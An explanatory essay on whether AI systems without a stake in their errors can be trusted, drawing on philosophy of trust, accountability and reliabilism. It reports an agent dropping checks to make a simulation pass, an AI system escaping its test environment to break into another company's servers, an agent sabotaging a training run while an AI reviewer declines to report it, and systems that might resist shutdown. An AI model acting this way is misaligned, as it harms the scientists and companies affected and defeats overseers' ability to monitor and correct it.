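# Whether AI systems that face no consequences for error can be trusted

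## What trust, reliance and accountability mean

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now give advice that people used to get from an accountant or a lawyer. An accountant who gets something wrong can lose clients or even the right to practise, but a language model faces no such consequences. Some people think this makes language models unfit for trust, while others think only their record of being right matters. The dispute is hard to follow without clear definitions, because "trust" and "accountability" each have several everyday meanings.

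The consumer organisation Which? asked AI tools "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?", deliberately overstating the £20,000 that a UK saver can put into ISAs, accounts in which savings grow free of tax, each year. Neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot corrected the figure, and both gave advice that could have led a saver to break the rules of HMRC, the UK tax authority. If a human tax adviser made the same mistake, the client could complain, refuse to pay the fee or sue for the loss, and any professional body the adviser belonged to could open a disciplinary case. A saver misled by a chatbot can stop using it, but the company that runs it may not hear about the error, and the program is unchanged when it answers the next question.

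When an AI system makes an error, the person who relied on it usually bears the consequences. In the United States, a wrongly claimed deduction can cost the taxpayer a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, plus interest, according to GOBankingRates' *4 AI-Generated Tax Errors To Keep an Eye Out for*. A Fox News opinion piece, *AI tax filing sounds easy* (2026), complains that an AI, unlike a tax professional, bears no responsibility for such a penalty. This slightly overstates the difference, since a human adviser's client may well be penalized too, but that client can go back to the adviser. An Adobe poll cited in CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* (2026) found that about 26% of people were using AI to file their 2025 returns, up from 11% the year before.

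Correcting a chatbot normally doesn't change the model behind it. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next word (or piece of a word). The chatbot picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is complete. This is why the same question can bring different answers, as Black Enterprise's *Tax Returns With ChatGPT* (2026) notes. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers inside the model. Training adjusts those numbers a little at a time so that output which matches existing text, or which earns a better score, becomes more likely. After training, the developer normally leaves the numbers alone, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A user who types that the limit is £20,000 will often get an apology and a better answer, because the complaint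 is now part of the text that the model works from, but the next customer gets the same model as before. Some products store notes about a user and add them to later conversations, which changes the input and not the model. A company can also train a later version on old conversations, which does change the model, but the company decides when to do so.

### Reliance and trust

The organisation Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults in September 2025 for *Can you trust AI?*. Around half of the AI users among them said they trusted the information they got to a "great" or "reasonable" extent. Some may have meant only that the answers tend to be right, and others something closer to the trust they have in a family doctor. Philosophers use "reliance" for acting on the expectation that something will perform, and most of them reserve "trust" for something more than that.

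*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) uses the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition of reliance. On this definition, to rely on a person, an artefact or a natural process is to act on the supposition that it will do a particular thing. A driver relies on a seat belt in this sense. If the belt snaps, the driver may have a claim against the manufacturer but cannot hold the belt itself accountable.

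The best-known test for what trust adds to reliance comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Someone who trusts can be betrayed, or at least let down, while someone who merely relies can only be disappointed. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had counted on his habits and not on his good will towards them. An actual clock is an even clearer example, since it can disappoint its owner by stopping but cannot betray anyone.

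For Baier, then, trust is reliance on another person's good will. When you trust someone, you accept that she could harm you or be indifferent to you, but you expect good will instead. You usually also give her some discretion over how to look after what you have left in her care. This describes the tax adviser well, since the point of hiring one is to avoid checking every line yourself.

In another of Baier's examples, somebody has poisoned food at the local shop, and the customers have nowhere else to buy. They may go on shopping there because they count on new security guards to deter poisoners, or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," Baier writes. On her account, a person's fear of loss gives others a reason to rely on him, but it is no substitute for good will. Baier allows that a customer may rely on the shopkeeper's wish for profit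 and also trust him not to want anyone hurt. But an adviser who takes care only because he could lose his licence for a mistake is, in her terms, someone to rely on rather than trust.

Katherine Hawley, another philosopher, thought that reliance becomes trust when the other party has made a commitment, rather than when they have good will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* sets out her view. Suppose a colleague who is bad at judging quantities keeps bringing too much lunch to work, and you eat the leftovers. You rely on her, but you have no reason to feel betrayed on the day she brings just enough, because she never committed to feeding you. Now suppose the two of you regularly enjoy eating together, she describes what she'll bring tomorrow, and you say how much you're looking forward to it. If that amounts to a commitment, you can reasonably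 expect an apology when she turns up with nothing, regardless of her motive. It would be a mistake to feel betrayed by a shelf that collapses under a vase, because the shelf has made no commitment.

I think most clients would agree that Hawley's account suits professional advice better than Baier's, because an adviser has undertaken to do the work properly and they may know little about his feelings.

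A chatbot is harder to classify. It may write "I'll make sure you stay within your allowance" when nobody has committed to anything. The company behind it may have made a commitment in its terms of service or advertising. But Hawley doubted that people can trust groups at all, because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance does not hold for them. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, grants that her arguments shift the burden of proof to those who disagree, and responds with an account of trust based on commitment. The philosopher Karen Jones counted firms and government bodies among the things that have wills, and she allowed for trust in agents "natural or artificial", though not in machinery.

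If trust requires some kind of motive, AI systems cannot be trustworthy. As Zanotti and colleagues set out the argument, something is trustworthy only if it has the right motivations or good will, or honours moral obligations, and AI systems meet none of these conditions. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense". The argument implies that neither "trustworthy" nor "untrustworthy" applies to a chatbot, just as no colour applies to a number, whereas a swindler is untrustworthy in the full sense.

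*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) reaches the same conclusion by examining the components of trust one at a time. People can have confidence in an AI system and believe in its competence, and they are vulnerable to what it does. But it cannot betray them, and it has no motive for helping them. Ryan therefore holds that people can rely on AI but not trust it, and he worries that talk of trust shifts responsibility away from those who build and use the system.

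Others would broaden the definition of trust to include objects. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, describes several such accounts. For C. Thi Nguyen, to trust something is to rely on it without stopping to question it, so a climber can trust a rope. For Philip Nickel, trust means giving something discretion and expecting it to serve its purpose, and the designer is to blame if it fails. Viehoff also objects that the stricter view, on which only agents can properly be trusted, implies that only agents can properly be distrusted, so people lose a natural way of talking about a bad machine.

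The choice between the words "trust" and "reliance" matters less than the intensity of the debate suggests. Ryan and Nguyen could agree on how often a chatbot gets the ISA limit right, and the saver would still have to decide whether to act on its answer. The richer notion of trust adds a claim on somebody when things go wrong. Below, "trust" has that richer sense, and "trustworthy" means having the properties that make trust appropriate or, for those who accept the weaker reading, that make reliance appropriate.

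### Accountability

The definition of accountability that fits best here comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). It describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a superior, a court, a journalist or a professional tribunal. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

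Bovens uses "may" deliberately, because for him the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often cannot punish but can still secure redress, and because some forums reward good conduct. The consequences can be formal, such as fines or disciplinary measures, or informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

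A chatbot meets part of this definition. The saver can ask why it accepted £25,000, question the explanation it produces, and judge that explanation poor. But the program has no obligation to anyone and faces no consequences afterwards, and its explanation is more generated text that may not describe how it reached the answer. The actor in Bovens's definition could instead be the company. Here he points to the "problem of many hands", in which outsiders struggle to work out who did what because many people contributed to the outcome. A forum can avoid this problem by holding the whole organisation to account. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, as a medical tribunal does with a physician, which is fairer but much harder.

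"Accountability" is also used more loosely, to praise how someone behaves. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can call an actor to account. A developer can claim the virtue for its product even when no such arrangement exists.

Liability, blame and correction are often confused with accountability as a mechanism. Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair harm, and a company can settle a claim without explaining its conduct. Blame is the judgement that someone did wrong. People blame others who answer to no forum, and a forum may approve of an actor's conduct after hearing an explanation. Correction is a change made after an error to make it less likely to recur. It requires neither blame nor explanation, as when an engineer fixes a chatbot's handling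 of ISA limits. Bovens similarly distinguishes accountability from control, since orders and financial incentives can steer conduct without requiring anyone to justify it.

### Four meanings of "consequences for error"

When people say that an AI system faces no consequences for error, they may be denying any of four things.

The most familiar kind of consequence is a sanction, which punishes an agent for breaking a norm by taking away something the agent wants to keep. An adviser who might lose his licence faces a consequence of this kind. The threat can affect his conduct before anything goes wrong, since Bovens observes that actors anticipate a forum's negative judgement and adjust in advance. But it works only if the agent minds the loss. The argument that a speaker with nothing to lose deserves no trust is mainly about this kind of consequence.

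Correcting the agent requires much less. The adviser looks up the limit and gets it right next time, with or without embarrassment. A developer can retrain a language model to make the same mistake less often, whether or not the model minds. Errors can therefore have consequences for a model in this sense, though an error in ordinary use has none unless somebody notices it and acts.

The consequences of an AI system's errors can also fall on those who take responsibility for its output, such as the company that runs a chatbot or the professional who signs a document drafted with one. This improves the output only if they can check it more carefully or change the system. But those responsible do not always bear the consequences. *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) reported that incorrect answers from the US tax authority's own chatbots could lead taxpayers to file incorrect returns.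 The taxpayer then has to correct the return.

Finally, events can reveal an error, as when a bridge sags, a patient fails to recover, or a forecast date passes without the predicted event. This feedback from reality differs from approval or disapproval, because a confident wrong answer can please its reader. It doesn't require anyone to suffer, but without it a sanction or correction may well be misdirected. With taxes, the feedback can arrive years late or not at all. Fox News points out that a mistake the IRS misses can spread to later returns, because people use last year's return as the template for the next one.

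## The argument that a speaker with nothing to lose cannot be trusted

Deb Roy, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues in *Words Without Consequence* (*The Atlantic*, 2026) that the risks of saying false things anchor human speech, and that a chatbot's words lack this anchor. In a passage that MIT News reprinted, he writes that social sanction, legal penalty and loss of reputation "presuppose a continuous agent whose future can be made worse by what they say". In his view, a language model provides no such agent, so the stakes "have nowhere to attach".

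Roy's word "continuous" matters because a tax adviser who misleads a client on Monday is still the same person when the client complains on Friday. A chatbot company, however, may run one model in thousands of independent conversations at once and may have replaced it by the time a client discovers a mistake, so it would be hard to identify what to punish.

Roy also claims that the problem would remain even if AI never made a mistake. His complaint therefore differs from the familiar one that chatbots invent facts, which would not apply to a good enough model. His is also harder to accept, because it is unclear what UK savers would be missing if a chatbot gave them all the correct ISA limit every year.

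Whether a speaker with nothing to lose can be trusted depends on why a speaker's stake matters. Some people think that fear of loss keeps a speaker careful. Others think that only a speaker with something to lose can give the hearer a commitment. Still others care less about loss than about whether errors ever change the source, or whether the source cares about the truth. These are four different arguments, and an objection that defeats one may not affect the others.

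### Deterrence

Nathan DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, writes about AI agents, which are language models that can operate software as well as produce text. In his main example, an agent must rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. The simulation may have failed because its physics is wrong. The agent could make the run finish by damping the calculation more heavily, by accepting a less exact solution, or by dropping the check that would reveal, say, energy appearing from nowhere. Each of these would complete the task but hide the evidence that the scientists need.

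A human scientist could take the same shortcuts, but she would know that she might lose her job or her standing among colleagues if they were discovered. The agent has no job or standing to lose. If its shortcut comes to light, the people around it investigate, change the system and bear any consequences. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, uses the term "accountability asymmetry" for this mismatch, in which an AI system selects the action and people or institutions bear the consequences.

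1. It is reasonable to trust someone with a decision only if something discourages them from harmful shortcuts before they decide.
2. For people, the prospect of losing work, standing or freedom provides some of that discouragement.
3. An AI system has no future of its own that a bad decision could damage.
4. Therefore the usual grounds for trusting a person with a decision do not carry over to an AI system.

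DeBardeleben leaves room for using AI agents, but he thinks the safeguards have to come from somewhere else. He thinks a program that only summarises logs needs far fewer safeguards than one that can change an experiment's inputs. He also defines trust as willingness to delegate once someone has assessed and bounded the risk, which is closer to what most philosophers call reliance.

DeBardeleben argues that an agent can foresee consequences well and still not behave as if it bore them. It may correctly predict that a less exact solution will hide a fault and choose it anyway, if finishing the run earns a large enough reward. Better prediction makes agents safer in many ordinary cases, but under a badly chosen goal it also helps them find shortcuts whose harm appears only later.

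He also does not accept that retraining a model punishes it. Dismissal matters to a scientist because it changes her future, whereas retraining changes a piece of software. He writes that both are feedback, but that only dismissal involves accountability.

The distinction is sound, but it is less clear why it should worry someone who just wants the simulation done properly. Training also takes effect before the choice. If a developer penalises a model in training each time it drops a check, the model becomes less likely to drop one later, whether or not it has a stake of its own. DeBardeleben correctly answers that training can instil a goal the developers did not intend, but he also grants that the threat of consequences is "often weak" among people. His argument requires some discouragement but identifies only one source of it. Whether facing consequences makes people more careful is a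 question for experiments.

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. A human tester would have known that breaking into another company's servers could mean prison, and might have stopped. But DeBardeleben attributes the break-in mainly to OpenAI's choices. The company had instructed the system to pursue advanced hacking, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. The system kept pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, so its lack of fear is at most part of the explanation.

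The philosopher Nancy Potter described a case that poses a bigger problem for the deterrence argument. As Ryan retells it, a sexist employer treats his female employees well only because he fears legal sanctions. Like the customers of Baier's shopkeeper, the women can rely on him without trusting him.

Potter's employer counts against the argument. He has the stake that an AI system lacks, and it makes him safe to work for without making him trustworthy. Giving a machine the same stake would therefore at most make it safe to use. A defender could reply that sanctions are only a backstop, that most people behave well for better reasons, and that the women might trust a decent employer and still be glad of the law. That seems right, but then they trust him because he is decent, and the law protects them if they are wrong about him. The deterrence argument therefore supports only a claim about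 reliance, that people have one reason for relying on each other that they don't have for relying on machines, though they may have other reasons for relying on machines.

### Commitment

If a colleague walks in with a wet umbrella, you can infer that it is raining, whether or not she wants you to know. Moran (2005), in *Getting told and being believed*, distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. He holds that by freely telling you something, a speaker gives you an assurance, which is a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. On this "assurance view", as Putriningrum summarises it in *The Importance of Sincerity*, if your colleague tells you that it is raining, your reason for believing her should be that she stands by what she said.

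The view explains a complaint that evidence alone does not. If a colleague tells you it is raining and you find it dry outside, you can go back and say "But you told me", whereas it would be absurd to say this to an umbrella that had made you think it was raining.

Moran's subject was people telling each other things, but others have asked whether a chatbot can tell anyone anything. Combining the two discussions gives this argument:

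1. A speaker who asserts something gives the hearer a commitment to its truth, and this commitment is the hearer's reason for taking the speaker's word.
2. Only a speaker whom others can sanction is able to give such a commitment.
3. Nobody can sanction a chatbot, because nothing that happens to it is bad for it.
4. Therefore a chatbot gives the hearer no commitment, and there is nobody's word to take.

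The requirement of sanction comes from Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion* (2025). They regard assertion as a social practice with norms, and they argue that something can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and those who deal with it can sanction it. After its first round of training, a language model produces likely continuations of text rather than descriptions. Further training for correctness may give its outputs the function of describing the world, but Butlin and Viebahn hold that even then nobody can sanction it.

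The argument relies on a mild sanction, the loss of credibility, which involves no court or employer. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) divides this sanction into three conditions. Other people must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and a loss of credibility must be bad for the speaker. People keep track of which chatbots are reliable. Some chatbots may also count as sensitive to this, since human ratings shape a model during training. But it is hard to see how a loss of credibility could be bad for a chatbot.

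Butlin and Viebahn use an imaginary thermometer to argue that this last condition is needed. Users press a button whenever a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. The users are tracking its accuracy and it responds, yet hardly anyone would say that it asserts that it is 20 degrees, or that pressing the button punishes it. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for anything to be bad for it. They see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

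Williams and Bayne accept much of this but doubt that assertion is all or nothing. They give the example of a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She may have only a hazy idea of what the word means, and she doesn't worry about her reputation for honesty. But she is doing something like what her older brother does when he says he went to the zoo, and she can learn from correction. Williams and Bayne call this "proto-assertion" and put chatbots in the same category, though for different reasons. A chatbot can often explain a claim, defend it when challenged, and withdraw it when shown that it is wrong. A thermometer can do none of these things, so the category excludes devices that merely display information.

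Not everyone accepts that assertion comes in degrees. Green and Michel, two philosophers whom Williams and Bayne quote, say that promising, asserting and betting are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". It is odd to say that someone has half promised. Williams and Bayne's view is more convincing, at least as a description of how children learn to talk. It supports giving the chatbot some status as a speaker, but it helps the hearer less. If a toddler says there is milk in the fridge and there isn't, her father has no complaint against her. Similarly, calling the chatbot a proto-asserter doesn't give a saver who was told the wrong ISA limit someone to hold responsible for the answer.

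Perhaps somebody else makes the commitment through the chatbot. Philip Nickel compared speaking machines to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to the shop for flour. The girl says the words, but her father is responsible for them. Williams and Bayne object that in a typical conversation with a general-purpose chatbot, nobody composes the answer or reads it before the user does, so it is unclear who is responsible in the way the father is. The comparison works better where an organisation has endorsed the output in advance, as when a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines.

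Butlin and Viebahn raise the other difficulty. Someone who reads out a script only passes on another person's assertion. A spokesperson who is free to improvise makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and people can hold her to them. A chatbot also improvises, but no one can hold it to anything. A company could still choose to take responsibility for its chatbot's answers, or a court could require it to.

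The commitment argument also proves less than it may seem to, because people can learn from things that assert nothing, such as a thermometer. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks that a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of make-believe in which its outputs are literally meaningless, but he still holds that people can gain knowledge from it, much as they do from scientific instruments. An assurance is also worth little by itself. Putriningrum objects that a speaker's sincerity does not guarantee that the hearer can tell what the speaker is committed to. An ill-informed speaker can sincerely give an assurance as easily as an expert can, so a hearer still needs some evidence that the speaker tends to be right.

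### Correction

Even if the recalibrating thermometer asserts nothing, it is a better thermometer than one that never changes. Some people who worry about AI care mainly about this difference, which is whether a source can change when it is wrong.

1. Every source of information makes mistakes.
2. People have reason to go on believing a source only if its mistakes tend to come to light and change what it produces afterwards.
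3. A chatbot's mistakes in ordinary use leave the model as it was.
4. Therefore people lack a reason to go on believing a chatbot.

*Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a social version of this argument as a hypothesis. It suggests that, because people cannot see into each other's minds, trust between them rests on how groups notice misconduct and push back against it, through guilt, gossip and the fear of exclusion. Its main evidence is a set of experiments by Fehr and Gächter (2002), in which people spent their own money to punish those who failed to cooperate, although they gained nothing material by it. Cooperation collapsed unless people could punish each other. These experiments tested whether people do their share, so they don't show that punishment makes anyone's statements more accurate.

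The essay concedes that people trust bridges and calculators, which feel no guilt. It answers that pain matters among people because it drives the process that corrects their judgement. But the comparison with bridges suggests that this process can happen entirely outside the thing that needs correcting. Engineers inspect a bridge, find the crack and repair it. Similarly, a developer can train the next version of a chatbot to avoid the mistakes of the last.

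*Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?* accepts that people correct AI systems from outside but regards this as second best. It argues that in a company, a person's unease guides them when the written rules don't cover a case, while an AI system has only what somebody wrote down. This may underestimate what people write down. Language models learn from novels, quarrels and letters of complaint as well as rules, and much of this text records how people react to conduct that no rule forbids. People can test whether a model has learned enough from it to recognise a shabby request that its developers never anticipated.

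A better reason for caution about the comparison is that a calculator performs a few operations, which its maker can check against known answers. A chatbot's users ask about anything, and its developer never hears about many of the wrong answers. So the correction argument does show that trust requires somebody to look for errors and be able to act on them. But this requirement has little to do with having something to lose, since a human adviser who never hears how his advice turned out also fails it, however much he has at stake.

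### Care for truth

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, took up this idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He separates "reckoning", the kind of calculation at which computers excel, from "judgment", which requires a commitment to the world itself and not just to a description of it. Someone with judgment notices and cares when a description no longer fits the world.

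When Which? asked ChatGPT and Copilot an ISA question that mentioned a £25,000 allowance, neither corrected the figure. An accountant would correct a client who made the same mistake, because she is thinking about his actual tax position. On Haugeland and Smith's view, we should expect a machine to which nothing matters to leave such an error uncorrected.

1. Judging that something is true involves caring whether it is true.
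2. Nothing matters to an AI system.
3. Therefore an AI system does not judge, and people should not trust it with questions that call for judgement.

Ryan supports the second premise by arguing that an AI system's decisions do not matter to it, because it cannot consciously feel anything about them. Williams and Bayne describe research that slightly complicates this picture. Marks and Tegmark found patterns of internal activity in two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they altered those patterns, the models treated false statements as true, and the reverse. So a model may well track truth internally, but it could do so without caring about truth, and the finding does not show that it cares.

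The weaker step in the argument is from caring to trust. Caring about the truth can improve someone's advice only through what she does, such as checking a figure or admitting that she doesn't know. Users can look for that conduct directly. A chatbot that reliably corrected the £25,000 figure would serve the saver as well as an accountant who cared. Caring does not guarantee good advice either, since physicians who cared about their patients bled them for centuries.

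Smith's defenders can answer that caring about the truth matters most in unfamiliar situations. Nobody can list in advance every false assumption a client might bring. A person who cares about the truth has a general reason to look out for them, while a program may have learned to catch only the common ones. This answer implies that chatbots will do markedly worse than people on problems unlike those in their training, so a good enough result by chatbots on such problems would count against it.

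### Relying on the machine and trusting its makers

Ryan thinks that people can rely on an AI system but not trust it, so he would have them reserve their trust for those who build and use it. He gives the example of eBay, where shoppers rely on the website to work and on its algorithms to suggest suitable products, but trust the company, or the people in it, to keep them from being cheated. Anyone who shares Hawley's doubts about trusting groups may think that shoppers only rely on the company too.

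Joanna Bryson (2018), an AI researcher, reaches a similar position with a shorter argument. In *AI & Global Governance*, she defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. She argues that software is nobody's peer, so nobody can trust it. She adds that nobody should need to, since people can build AI systems that allow for accountability. She also warns, in a passage that Ryan quotes, that designers who assign responsibility to an artefact are disowning responsibility for their own design.

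Pepijn Al's *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* adds another reason to direct trust at people, which is that they can respond to it. A friend trusted with a secret has an extra reason to keep it. Trusting YouTube's algorithm doesn't improve its recommendations, and blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn won't improve the next route, but the developers can respond to both trust and blame.

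One objection is that blaming developers would be unfair because they cannot foresee what a learning system will do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over such machines to take responsibility for them. Ryan disagrees, because he thinks any company that sells a product has a duty to see that it does no harm. He says a carmaker would look absurd if it denied responsibility for a crash because the car had made its own decision. He also thinks companies should take longer to release AI systems if the prospect of liability gives them reason to.

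DeBardeleben agrees that responsibility should rest with the organisation, and he does not want to make a model a legal person. But he worries that although liability gives a company a reason to be careful, it won't stop an agent that is about to drop a check on the simulation. He therefore proposes that no component should be the only one to approve an action it suggested. One component drafts the change, another examines it along with the evidence, sensitive actions need further approval, and somebody later reviews the record to see whether the checks have been getting weaker.

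A second AI system may be a poor reviewer of the first if the two are similar. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. An AI judge that reviewed the episode shared the agent's objection and declined to report the sabotage. Human colleagues also cover for each other, but a company would be unwise to pay for a second review that is bound to reach the same conclusion as the first.

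A saver may use a chatbot as he would a calculator and complain to the company when it goes wrong. This arrangement, in which the chatbot gives the answers and the company takes responsibility for them, is attractive to him. It answers the commitment argument only if the company does accept that responsibility, and a company that offers a chatbot for general use may be unwilling to vouch for everything the chatbot says.

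### Giving an AI system something to lose

If the trouble is that AI systems have no stake, an obvious remedy is to give them one. A developer might build an agent that keeps a reputation from one job to the next, loses access to work after serious errors, and is trained to avoid that loss.

DeBardeleben thinks penalties could in principle deter AI systems. Most systems in use today have no lasting preferences about their own future, but future systems might have an interest in continuing to operate or in keeping a good reputation. He doubts that penalties would make them safer, because a system that wants to keep its authority has a reason to resist shutdown and hide its defects. Sanctions would work only if they were reliable and gave the system no new reason to escape control, which he calls a demanding condition.

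The agent in his simulation example might drop the check even without a stake, because that is the quickest way to finish the run. A stake would give it a further reason to hide what it had done.

*Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?* shares the concern but allows that such a system might become trustworthy. It argues that a drive to survive becomes a motive for deception when the system does not depend on the people around it. Humans, it argues, developed guilt because their survival depended on other people, and an AI system might develop something comparable if it sought to persist and could do so only through its relationship with humanity. The essay imagines building survival into the system's rewards and making its continued operation depend on human decisions over a long period. It admits that nobody could design what would emerge, or know that anything would. As a safety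 proposal, this is close to a gamble, because a drive to survive that failed to produce the hoped-for dependence would leave people worse off.

Even penalties that worked would achieve less than their supporters might hope. An agent that behaved well for fear of losing its access to work would be in the position of Potter's employer. It would also have an incentive to look right, which can conflict with caring about being right. A reputation score would not by itself meet Butlin and Viebahn's condition, because a falling score is bad for a system only if the system is conscious or cares about something. If developers built a system that could suffer from its penalties, people could wrong it, and the developers would need a better reason for building it than getting more careful tax advice.

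### Accuracy and what speakers owe

Roy's infallible AI offers a way to sort the four arguments. If a chatbot never gave a wrong answer or took a harmful shortcut, there would be nothing to deter or correct, so the deterrence and correction arguments must be about accuracy, or good performance more generally. So is most of the argument from care. Smith might insist that a machine without judgement could never become infallible, but that is still a claim about how often it would be wrong.

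The commitment argument would still hold even if this chatbot were accurate. A saver who learned the right limit from it would have a figure that nobody had vouched for. Pepijn Al similarly says that a hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy, even if its care were perfect. Many patients would still accept that care, though, because they would recover.

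Roy's claim that the problem would remain even if the speaker were infallible makes sense only if being open to penalties is part of giving one's word. His list of penalties may sound like an argument about deterrence, but if penalties mattered because they keep speakers careful, an infallible speaker would not need them.

People already seem to judge each other by both standards. *Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?* cites research by the psychologists Skowronski and Carlston showing that one betrayal weighs heavily against a long record of honesty, while one failure does little damage to a reputation for competence. Someone who asks a chatbot for the ISA limit mostly cares about its competence, but someone who wants a promise, or a surgeon's assurance that she has looked at the scan herself, needs it to come from a person. Because existing chatbots make mistakes, even someone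 who only wanted the number may end up looking for a person who owes him an explanation.

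## The view that a good track record is enough

If a good track record is enough, a saver can act on the answers of any source that is right often enough on his kind of question, whether it is an accountant, a chatbot or a clock. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) raises the possibility that language models are like reliable clocks, which people learn from by reading them rather than by taking their word.

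Defenders of this view can accept most of the commitment argument, since a person can rely on a clock to catch a train without anyone's assurance that it is right. The stronger versions of the view also require more than a high score, because a source can score well for bad reasons.

### Believing results that nobody can check step by step

A computer that simulates an epidemic performs far more steps than anyone could follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls such a process "epistemically opaque", meaning that a person does not know all the steps that matter to its result. If people should believe a result only after checking every step, they should not believe simulations.

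Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reject that condition. They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good espresso makes it more likely that the next cup will be good if it came from a reliable machine, but not if an unreliable machine produced it by luck. The person drinking it doesn't need to know how the machine works.

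Durán and Formanek call their version "computational reliabilism". Researchers may believe a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Formanek also ask scientists for reasons to think the simulation is reliable, whereas Goldman did not require people to know that the process behind their belief is reliable. For instance, a simulation that uses random numbers is no more reliable than its random number generator, so somebody should have tested the generator too. They admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

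### Evidence besides a success rate

Researchers can check that a simulation solves its equations correctly and compare its results with measurements. They can also check whether models built in different ways agree, and how well the same techniques worked in earlier projects. They can ask experts whether the assumptions and results are plausible. Durán and Formanek regard expert opinion alone as weak evidence, however, because it can be idiosyncratic.

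Agreement between models is probably the least familiar of these. Durán and Formanek describe work by Ajelli and colleagues, who simulated an epidemic in Italy in two ways. One simulation represented individual people and their contacts, and the other represented regional populations linked by travel. Both gave nearly the same timing for the epidemic's peak, but the regional simulation gave a share of people infected that was 5% to 10% higher, because it assumed that people mixed evenly. The researchers therefore had more reason to trust the timing than the size. Such agreement is weaker evidence when the models share assumptions, and these two started from the same initial conditions.

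In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the idea to machine learning. He writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but a propensity, or tendency, to give correct outputs across a suitable range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. Past results are evidence of this tendency, as are careful data collection, a good fit with established science, and debate among scientists who try to replicate the results.

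Durán illustrates the danger of relying on accuracy alone with a program by computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, which sorted about 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals and was right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still denies that anyone has grounds to believe a man is a criminal because of his facial traits. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the program's categories have little connection to any accepted science.

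The missing science matters even to someone who cares only about results, because without it nobody can say whether the pattern would hold for other photographs. Even if it did, the 95% accuracy figure would be misleading. About two in five of the photographs showed people whom the police wanted or the courts had convicted. Suppose police used the program on 10,000 people of whom only 100 were criminals, and it was 95% accurate for criminals and non-criminals alike. It would flag 95 of the criminals and 495 of the 9,900 others, so about five in six of the people it flagged would be innocent.

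Some evidence of unreliability is available before a system has any record. Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients radiation overdoses because of software faults. According to Durán, its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop a software failure from causing a catastrophe. An inspector could have noticed these problems before the machine hurt anyone.

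A system may also be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients. It succeeded in the US market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. This doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, because its outputs were compared with clinicians' opinions rather than patients' outcomes. A track record is most valuable when a system's answers can be checked against what actually happened, as with a forecast or a patient's recovery.

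### Accuracy without explanation or good motives

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) uses this example to argue against requiring a medical AI system to justify each recommendation in terms of causes and medical principles. He argues that when doctors' knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce and verify it.

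London also points out in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that clinicians overestimate their ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue actuarial methods, which combine facts about a patient by a fixed rule and are often more accurate than clinicians. A hospital that rejects the more accurate method because nobody can explain it asks its patients to accept more errors in return for an explanation.

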